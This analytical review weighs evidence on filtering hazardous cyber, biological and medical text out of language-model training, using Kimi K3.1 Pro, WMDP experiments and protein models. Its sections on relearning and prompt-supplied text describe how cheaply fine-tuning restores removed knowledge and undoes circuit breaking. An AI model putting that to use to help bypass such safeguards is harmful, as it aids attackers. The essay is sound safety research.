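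A security classifier could still be a useful first stage for a filter. *RedSage*'s search selected about 0.5% of FineWeb's documents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist flagged 8.42% of theirs. (*RedSage* gives the share as 0.77%, but its totals of 125 million and 24.5 billion documents imply 0.5%.) A slower, more careful classifier could then search the selected documents for attack instructions. But the first stage might miss a web page about programming that contains one hazardous script.

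### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarizes what the company disclosed. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training stages grew. It traced this to two sources:

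- security text in the general data for mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining
- security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success

Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other models as well:

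| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally capable and differed on only two tasks, one version would solve both half the time. Reliably detecting a drop from 90.5% to 81% would take roughly 200 tasks. The gap between Kimi K3 and its successor is much too large to be luck.

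The accounts of the announcement don't describe how Moonshot identified the material, and Moonshot appears not to have disclosed its method. Moonshot could have used a term list, a classifier, or existing labels in the data. Reinforcement learning tasks would be easier to identify, because a developer usually knows what each set of tasks is for. Even Maier's summary, the most detailed, doesn't give the amount of text removed or the method's recall or precision.

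The result also probably does not measure the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) says that the company removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus", but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. The new model presumably inherited whatever Kimi K3 learned about security from its pretraining text.

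Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing an open model that would push cyber capabilities beyond the most advanced available anywhere. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, and it argues that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software. Finding a flaw takes largely the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or attack it, so any effective removal of cyberattack knowledge would also make the model less useful for repairs.

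### Whether coding skill can replace the missing text

A model trained without any text about attacks might still work them out from what it learned about how programs behave in general. If so, even a filter that removed all such text would have a limited effect.

The Kimi scores are the best evidence for this. The released model, trained with the security material removed, solved about ten more tasks than Kimi K3. Training with that material raised the gain to about twelve, so general training seems to account for most of the improvement. Moonshot's search may instead have missed much of the material, which nobody can rule out without a recall figure. The model also built on Kimi K3's pretraining, so it already had some knowledge of security.

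In the early version of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cyber questions are about a piece of code or a network message. A capable programmer could answer some of these by reading the code closely, without having studied attacks. The Moonshot test also supplied the source code and a hint, so a model needed less prior knowledge than it would to find the flaw unaided.

Kimi K3 itself also provides evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in cybersecurity. In a test of exploit development by British and American government institutes, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi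 K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A high score on general tests evidently doesn't guarantee skill at attacks. But Kimi K3 was also far behind in mathematics, so it may have been weaker at difficult reasoning in general, rather than trained on too little security text.

Yu and colleagues tested the value of security text more directly by continuing the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their collection. The model's combined score on several security tests rose by 15.9%. Many of these tests cover facts and definitions, which a model can't deduce from knowing how to program. The result shows that the text supplies this kind of knowledge, but the finding may not apply to writing a working exploit.

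An experiment by Li and colleagues could have helped settle this, but their paper describes it inconsistently. They made a model unlearn cyber knowledge, trained it further, and found that its WMDP score recovered. In the text, they say the further training used the harmless passages, which would mean that ordinary programming text was enough to restore the score. In the caption of their graph, they say it used the hazardous ones. Even if the text is right, unlearning may only have hidden the knowledge, and a model that never had it might not learn it so easily.

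Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills that are so closely tied to defensive ones. To get a clearer answer, developers would have to train two models from scratch on the same code, one with security text and one without, as Anthropic did for other weapons. They would also have to check a sample of the filtered corpus for remaining security text. Otherwise, a high score from the filtered model could mean either that coding skill was enough or that the filter had missed too much.

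## What models trained on the blocklisted data still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compared what the models had learned about biology. No one has yet run this experiment for cyberattacks.

Each of their models has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same total. The other settings were identical, so differences in the scores should come from the missing documents. They could also come from chance, because the team released only one model per filter and nobody knows how much two runs on the same data would differ.

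The models are weak even by 2025 standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of WMDP's biology questions, and used the remaining compute for filtering experiments.

### Two tests with different results

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and the team made two stricter tests from them.

The first is a multiple-choice test without the most guessable questions. The team gave three larger open models only the four answer options for each question. All three picked the right answer for 405 questions, so the team dropped those and kept the other 868.

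The second is a cloze test, which gives the model each question without the list of options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options listed, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. The other 1,076 still include many of the guessable questions.

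| | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Unfiltered model | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Share of above-chance score that survived | 58% | None |

The last row comes from the same calculation as for Anthropic's filter:

multiple choice: (35.37 − 25) / (42.97 − 25) = 10.37 / 17.97 ≈ 58%

cloze: (24.44 − 25) / (36.34 − 25) = −0.56 / 11.34, or slightly less than nothing

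Both shares are uncertain because a different set of questions would have given somewhat different scores. If we account for chance only in the filtered model's score, the surviving share is between about 40% and 75% on multiple choice and at most 18% on the cloze test. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

On multiple choice, the blocklist did only a little better than Anthropic's classifier, which left 67% of the above-chance score intact. The difference is within the margin of error. O'Brien and colleagues' result looks much stronger than Anthropic's mainly because of the cloze test.

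### Guessing from the options

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowledge of the subject. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP's biology questions scored 46% by O'Brien and colleagues' count and 42% in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). That paper also reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. It found 172 questions that a small Google model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. For 39 of these, the model did just as well without seeing the question.

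Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a small model trained to pick the correct answer from the options alone reached strikingly high accuracy on several popular tests. The paper argues that this happens because multiple choice only requires a model to tell a correct answer from incorrect ones, which can be much easier than producing it.

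Dropping the 405 guessable questions should have reduced this problem, but it didn't bring the multiple-choice result any closer to the cloze result. O'Brien and colleagues report scores for each group of questions:

| | All 1,273 | The 405 guessable | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Blocklist alone | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Surviving share | 54% | 50% | 53% |

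(The scores for the 868 questions differ slightly from those in the first table. The paper gives three different scores for the unfiltered model on this test, from 42.97% to 43.55%, without explaining why.)

The filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score in every group. On the guessable questions, it scored 24 points lower than the unfiltered model, so guessing from these options evidently takes some knowledge of biology.

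*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example where the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could use a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also work out that the missing question is probably about recycling, which takes real knowledge. Both count as guessing without the question.

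Models can also beat chance on the remaining 868 questions without seeing them. The three larger models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% overall without the questions. Subtracting the 405 questions that all three got right leaves about 34%, 29% and 27% on the rest. If a model that knew nothing would score 34% rather than 25%, the blocklisted model would have kept only about 20% of the above-chance score. With 27% as the baseline, it would have kept 53%. The 27% baseline is probably closer, because the three guessing models are much larger than the ones in the experiment.

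### More evidence on the test formats

Some of the team's other results suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any new biological knowledge:

- **Annealing.** According to EleutherAI's model card, annealing raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38.25% to 42.97%, while its cloze score barely moved, from 36.06% to 36.34%. The annealing data included over 28 million worked examples of tasks, many of them multiple-choice, so the model may have become better at taking tests.
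- **Tampering with internal signals.** The team used 32 practice questions to find a change to a model's internal signals that made it answer correctly. The change raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions surprisingly far, but not their cloze scores. Thirty-two questions can't supply the facts needed for hundreds of others.
- **False biology.** The team also trained filtered models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that text with a biological flavour made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

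Neither result is conclusive, because annealing also included many scientific papers and some of the rewritten papers kept basic facts intact. But together, the two results suggest that not all of the 10-point margin above chance is knowledge that survived filtering.

The filter's removal of practice questions from the training data does not explain why the filtered model scored lower. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by giving the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice examples, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

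The cloze test has the opposite weakness and can miss knowledge that a model has. The probability of an answer depends partly on its wording, so a common phrase can score higher than a correct answer in unusual words. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes one correction, dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length but don't mention correcting for how common the wording is. The model also can't compare the options, which the 2022 paper counts as a drawback.

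Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, scored 52.42% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, nine points more than the unfiltered model. But its cloze score was 36.15%, about the same as the unfiltered model's. Either the extra nine points came entirely from better test-taking, or the cloze test didn't measure some of Gemma's knowledge.

### How much knowledge survived

Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four. The scores then translate into numbers of known answers:

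| | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 208 of 868 | 163 of 1,076 |
| Blocklist alone | 120 of 868 | 0 of 1,076 |

The blocklist deleted 34.5 million web documents. If the multiple-choice figures are right, the model trained on the remaining data still learned more than half of what it would have learned without the filter, and it must have done so from proxy documents that the blocklist missed or from harmless documents that happen to contain the answers. If the cloze figures are right, the deleted documents contained nearly everything the unfiltered model had used to learn these facts.

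A third possibility is that models often have some knowledge relevant to a question, but not enough to answer it. A model that ruled out one wrong option on every question and picked randomly from the other three would score 33.3%, only slightly below the blocklisted model's 35.37%. General biology, which the filter was meant to leave in place, would often be enough to rule out an option.

The blocklisted model probably lost most of the specific facts that the unfiltered one could recall but kept enough general knowledge to narrow down the options, which seems the most likely explanation for much of its remaining multiple-choice score. Some specific facts probably survived too, since the cloze test could have missed them. The surviving share of specific knowledge is plausibly well below 58% but above zero, and these two tests can't give a more precise estimate.

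Open-ended questions graded by experts would avoid both problems, though models this weak might give few usable answers. Because these models were not trained to follow instructions, the team chose formats in which a model only has to select an answer.

### The blocklist alone and the two-stage filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried the blocklist and the two-stage filter in every combination across pretraining and annealing. EleutherAI's model card also lists a model trained with the classifier's threshold set to 0.5.

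| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |
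| Two-stage at 0.5 | Two-stage at 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |

The four stricter filters removed about the same amount of proxy knowledge. Their scores differ by less than three points on either test, which could easily be due to chance. Using the blocklist alone at both stages gave the lowest cloze score but not the lowest multiple-choice score.

The two-stage filter therefore seems the better choice. It removed about half as many documents in annealing, with no clear loss of effectiveness. It also gave slightly better general scores, although the averages exaggerate the benefit. Most of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.08% and the model in the third row 54.05%. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have improved this skill, and LAMBADA scores also vary widely for other reasons, since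 annealing alone lowered the unfiltered model's score by 16 points. Without LAMBADA, the averages for all six models lie between 58.3% and 59.2%.

The differences on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, are small but more informative. Both models whose annealing data was filtered only with the blocklist lost about 1.7 points, while the two whose annealing data went through the stricter two-stage filter lost 0.1 and 1.0. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain a 1.7-point drop, but random variation in training could. These scores don't show whether the loss was concentrated in biology. The team describes its main filters as having a minor effect on separate high school and college biology questions.

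The filter at 0.5 may be the most efficient. It removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist but achieved 65% of the blocklist's reduction in the multiple-choice score and 59% of its reduction in the cloze score. The documents that only the blocklist removed account for the rest of each reduction, so they evidently contained far less proxy knowledge per document.

### Whether a score near chance shows high recall

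O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-random scores that their filters had sufficiently high recall. That is reasonable if "sufficiently" means enough to lower these scores for these models. The scores don't support a specific recall figure such as 98%, and the multiple-choice score isn't near chance.

The team's own models illustrate one problem with the inference, which is that a model can score at chance and still retain a great deal of knowledge. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing when the subject comes up. They used it on the unfiltered model, which had been trained on every document the blocklist would have deleted. The strongest version scored 27.42% on multiple choice and 24.44% on the cloze test, the same cloze score as the blocklisted model. Its scores rose again after a little further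 training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

The blocklisted model had no such mechanism for suppressing what it had learned, and further training on Wikipedia text did not raise its scores. This suggests more strongly than the original scores did that the model had never learned most of the material.

But a model can fail to learn a fact even when the filter misses many of the documents that contain it. Suppose 50 documents mention a fact and a model of this size must be trained on 20 of them to learn it. A filter with 98% recall leaves one document and a filter with 70% recall leaves 15, so the model doesn't learn the fact in either case, and its score can't be used to tell the two filters apart. A larger model might need only five documents, in which case it would learn the fact if the filter had 70% recall.

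The results for the different filters fit this. The blocklist catches at least as much of the relevant text as the two-stage filter, but the cloze scores differ by only 14 questions: 24.44% with the blocklist used throughout training and 25.74% with the two-stage filter used throughout. Once a filter catches enough of the relevant text, catching more has no visible effect on a test like this.

A difference might appear in stronger models. On the full set of biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79%, while OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 67.32%. Nobody has trained a model on OLMo's scale with this blocklist, and such a model would not necessarily score near chance.

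The drop from 36% to 24% on the cloze test does rule out very low recall, since it would be very hard to explain if the blocklist had caught only a tenth of the relevant documents. But the scores cover only subjects in WMDP, so, like the recall test on WMDP papers, they can't show how much the blocklist missed on other subjects.

### Text supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from the training data, but a user can still supply them in a prompt. To test whether filtered models could use facts supplied this way, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's forget papers. The models answered each question twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it in the prompt.

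The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models came close to the unfiltered model when given the abstracts, but didn't quite match it.

The task was easy. The team had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand, and every prompt contained the right abstract. The result shows that filtered models can still understand text on these subjects, but not that they could find the right papers themselves or combine many of them to solve a practical problem.

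Circuit breaking made filtered models fail this test even when the prompt contained the answer. But no model withstood further training on the subject combined with text about it in the prompt.

In a 2025 footnote, the team played down this weakness, arguing that a person who can search for hazardous text can read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since changed his mind, writing in autumn 2026 that he had based the argument too much on the chatbots of the time. He points out that he knows how to program and still gets tremendous help from AI agents that run his experiments. By the same reasoning, a model could help an attacker who already has the relevant papers.

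The weakness could be an advantage for a company that controls access to its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. An open-weight developer can't limit what text people give the model, because anyone can run it themselves.

### Relearning from further training

An attacker could also try to restore the missing knowledge through further training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on WMDP's forget papers, which are unusually good material for raising the scores because the test questions came from them. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The training ran for 10,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 in earlier studies of this kind.

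The filtered models improved on both tests but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model. Unfiltered models with circuit breaking returned to about the unfiltered level after only a little of the same training. O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they expect that enough good data would eventually undo the filtering.

In a 2025 University of Oxford press release, Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The experiment doesn't support that, since the models did acquire some of the missing knowledge.

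The further training was also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run takes close to 10 hours on a single H200 processor. At $5 an hour, that is about $50, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100.

The hours look right. At the pretraining speed O'Brien and colleagues reported, 305 million tokens would take just under nine hours on one processor, compared with more than 15,000 processor-hours to train the model originally. But "reversing" is too strong, because the models hadn't fully caught up after those 305 million tokens. It is more accurate to say that under $100 paid for a partial recovery. Full recovery would cost more, though doubling the length of the run would add only about $50.

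Maiwald and colleagues say their main assumption is that a suitable dataset is readily available. They add that some people may also lack the skill to train a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think data would be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That figure includes writing and checking thousands of questions, so the papers alone would have cost less. But WMDP deliberately covers only proxy knowledge, and material on the hazardous subjects themselves could be harder to collect.

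Data quality makes a difference, since models learned less from the documents the filter had removed than from WMDP's papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect this gap to narrow for someone who has all the removed text rather than just the sample they used.

Only a small part of the text may contribute much to what a model knows about weapons. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, trained the blocklisted model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the forget papers. The paper then identified the 10% of tokens that had contributed most to the model's WMDP performance and repeated the training without them. The model's error on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. A filter that deletes whole documents therefore probably discards a lot of text that contributes little to the knowledge it targets.

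Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and later trained the models on the removed sequences. This restored almost all of the lost performance and cost up to about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which suggests that relearning may also be more expensive for large language models. The experiment again depended on having the removed data.

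Other filtering methods may be harder to undo by retraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical text as a harmless substitute, models trained without whole documents took about 1.5 times as many tokens to retrain as models that had undergone unlearning. Models trained without individual tokens took 13 times as many. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a subject throughout pretraining, and finds that it takes substantially more retraining to undo than either kind of filtering. Even so, its two largest models matched an unfiltered one well before the retraining reached 0.08% of the length of pretraining, which would be 440 million tokens for a model trained on 550 billion.

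## How much models learn from the documents a filter misses

The models O'Brien and colleagues trained can't show how much a model learns from a missed document, because nobody knows how many proxy documents their filter missed. Other researchers have avoided this problem by removing data they can identify more reliably, such as Spanish stories or viral proteins. They leave a known share of it in the training data, or vary what they remove, and measure what the model learns.

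### Leaving a known share of the text in

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for hazardous text. The team knew which stories were Spanish, so they could leave any share of them unlabelled. Leaving 20% unlabelled simulates a search with 80% recall.

They called the amount of Spanish a model picks up from the unlabelled stories "leakage", and measured it in four steps:

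1. Train several ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and record how badly each predicts Spanish text. The results form a curve that converts an error into a number of Spanish tokens.
2. Train the model under test with some of the Spanish unlabelled, and measure its error on Spanish.
3. Use the curve to find how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same error.
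4. Divide that number by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data.

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 1 by definition. It deletes the labelled stories, and the model trains normally on the rest, so when the filter misses 144 million Spanish tokens, the result is an ordinary model trained on those 144 million tokens. Filtering can still be useful because the model never sees the deleted stories, but it learns as much from a missed story as it would without a filter.

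Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps the labelled stories in the training data but limits which parameters they can change. They reserved about 3% of each layer for Spanish. Labelled Spanish stories could change only these reserved parameters, while unlabelled stories could change any parameter. After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero, which erased whatever the model had stored there.

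With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model, at 64 million parameters, did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Its leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

The method works on unlabelled stories because the reserved parameters soon specialize in Spanish. An unlabelled Spanish story then mostly changes those parameters too, although nothing restricts its updates to them. The team checked this by measuring how strongly each kind of story affected each group of parameters.

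With removable parameters, a less thorough search could be enough. The model's effective exposure to the target text is the share the search misses multiplied by the leakage. With 60% recall and a leakage of 0.02, that would be 0.8%, less than the 2% exposure from a filter with 98% recall alone.

Weapons text would be harder to filter out than Spanish. Spanish made up about 60% of the training text, judging by the numbers, while proxy documents probably make up about 1% of DCLM. Spanish also shares few words with English, whereas hazardous biology shares much of its vocabulary with harmless biology.

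The leakage figures may also be too low. Zeroing parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which exaggerates how much it has forgotten. The team corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage measurements, because they wanted fewer settings to adjust there.

Their second experiment was more realistic. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classification service. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The table shows how much training an unfiltered model would need to match each result, as a share of its full training:

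| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete biology articles | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Also delete medicine, chemistry and environment | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Reserved parameters | 1% | 62% | 95% |

(Two figures exceed 100% because the filtered models spent the saved training time on other articles.)

Deleting the neighbouring subjects greatly reduced the model's knowledge of them but hardly reduced its knowledge of biology any further. Reserved parameters removed more knowledge of biology than either filter, but the model learned general knowledge slightly more slowly. All these figures measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for meaningful scores on a test such as WMDP.

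### Missing half of the documents

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on subjects closer to weapons work. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The four subjects together had 1% as many tokens as the general text, which is about the estimated prevalence of proxy documents in DCLM.

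In one experiment, they labelled only half of the training data, so a filter missed about half of the text on each subject. The filtered model predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. The model with removable parts did as well as an unfiltered model after 60%. (This is a different measure from leakage, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

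A filter with 50% recall therefore had very little effect. A model evidently learns much less from the second half of the text on a subject than from the first, so a filter has to remove most of the text to make much difference.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict the other filtering studies. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss as ineffective, but the original paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower conclusion.

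OpenAI removed CBRN text from gpt-oss's pretraining data with a filter it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general science and mathematics tests but was trained without the cut to the biology datasets. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing requests and gave both models biology tests. The two did about equally well, although Wallace and colleagues had expected o4-mini to do better.

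The comparison is some evidence about the effect of the halving, not the CBRN filter, since the paper reports no model trained without that filter. The models may also differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", which is a weaker claim than saying it was ineffective.

If OpenAI dropped documents at random, as downsampling usually means, halving those datasets was like applying a filter with 50% recall on every topic in them. The 85% figure suggests that this should have had little effect. The gpt-oss result is therefore compatible with the much larger effect of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, which probably removed far more than half of the relevant text.

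### Medical passages in documents that stay

A filter that judges whole documents can also miss relevant passages within them. A history of a war may include a page on field surgery, and the filter will probably keep the book. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how much models learn from such passages. They removed medical knowledge from models trained on FineWeb-Edu while trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

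They compared three treatments:

- **Document filtering** deletes every document that a classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** keeps the document, but the model gets no training in predicting its medical tokens. It can still read them as context for the words that follow.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to decide whether it is medical, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. A word list would also catch only "catheter" in "insert the catheter". Rathi and Radford wanted to remove the whole phrase, so their method for labelling the classifier's training examples spreads medical labels to neighbouring tokens.

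The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and each result is expressed as a slowdown. A slowdown of 10 means that a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

The usual rule for efficient training is to increase training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. By that rule, a 30-fold slowdown makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as a 330-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, and a 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as one with 22 million parameters.

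The second comparison is shaky. By the same rule, the largest model in the series took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, which has 61 million parameters. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to depend on extending the trend well below the smallest model, so "far more than 30" is a safer reading.

Prediction error also favours the token methods, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities, whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for loss masking, so they also tested the largest models with questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and token filtering lowered the score on one exam further than document filtering did. In written answers to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers 10 or 20 times rarer than in the unfiltered model (the paper gives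 both figures). Document filtering had a smaller effect.

In a separate test with 521-million-parameter models, the team tried filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less harm to biology knowledge, so the difference did not come simply from removing more text and accepting the damage.

Stray passages in unrelated documents can therefore teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford give the older example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of these contained a few words of French, and the model learned basic French from them. The biology blocklist will catch some stray passages, but only by deleting the documents that contain them.

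### Errors in the labels

To see how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier and flipped some at random, from medical to harmless and the reverse. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. With a share r flipped, the error rate becomes:

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Further errors did less damage once the labels were already poor.

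Random errors leave a little text about every medical topic in the training data. A term list's errors are systematic because they depend on vocabulary, so a model trained on the remaining text might learn almost nothing about most topics and nearly everything about one. The average score could be the same with either kind of error.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold to remove more of the target text, though this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works because an aggressive filter still removes a larger share of the targeted medical text than of the rest. The model can still learn other subjects from what remains, though somewhat less well. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to filter aggressively.

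Labels for weapons text often come from an unreliable source, and when they do, it also matters whether they apply to single tokens or whole documents. In one test, a large classifier learned from the labels of a much smaller one. It became more accurate than the smaller classifier when the labels applied to single tokens, but less accurate when they applied to whole documents.

There is little other evidence on how classifier quality affects the trained model. *DETER*, which combines filtering with active suppression of a subject, acknowledges that the model still learns from missed documents. But the study used one classifier throughout and does not show what happens if it misses an entire branch of the subject.

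### Removing viruses and their relatives

Proteins are much easier to label than web pages. A public database records which organism each sequence came from, so a search for viral proteins can be nearly complete. Maiwald and colleagues used these records to filter the training data of their protein models, which learn by predicting hidden letters in the sequences.

One version of the filter removed all 434,907 viral sequences, 0.9% of the data. Another also removed every sequence that closely resembled a viral one, whatever organism it came from, for a total of 2.36 million sequences, or 4.8%.

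The table gives the increase in prediction error on viral proteins compared with an unfiltered model of the same size, in nats, a standard unit for such errors. Higher is worse. (One caption in the paper has this backwards.)

| Parameters | Viruses removed | Viruses and relatives removed | Added by removing relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | Too small to detect |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | Too small to detect |
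| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.086 |

For the largest model, an extra 0.173 nats is like having 19% more letters to choose from at each position, and 0.259 nats is like having 30% more.

Removing the relatives made no measurable difference to the two smallest models but increased the effect on the largest by half. Larger models evidently learn more about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones. Each viral sequence still contributed about nine times as much as each relative, since the relatives were more than four times as numerous and had half the effect.

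Some of the relatives may really be viral. Retroviruses insert their genes into their hosts' DNA, and animals carry many old copies. A database would list proteins from these copies under the animal. Retroviruses account for more than three quarters of the damage that virus removal did to the largest model, so their relatives could matter a great deal. Even a nearly complete set of labels can miss material from which a model can learn the same thing, because that material is listed under another name.

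With the wider filter, errors on non-viral proteins hardly changed. But the team measured those errors on a random sample, of which relatives would make up only about 4%, so damage to the model's knowledge of the relatives would barely have affected the average. When Shilov and colleagues tested the neighbouring subjects separately on Wikipedia, they found a severe loss.

Training the largest model on the removed sequences restored its lost performance for between $47 and $79. The range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested the model at only four points during this training, which was at most 0.4% as long as pretraining.

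A model might learn less from the same sequences scattered through pretraining than it did from this deliberate training. Still, the experiment shows that a model needs little target data once it has learned the related material.

### Filtering and model size

In all three areas, medical text, dual-use subjects and viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues saw this in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filter doesn't prevent. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from text on the subject.

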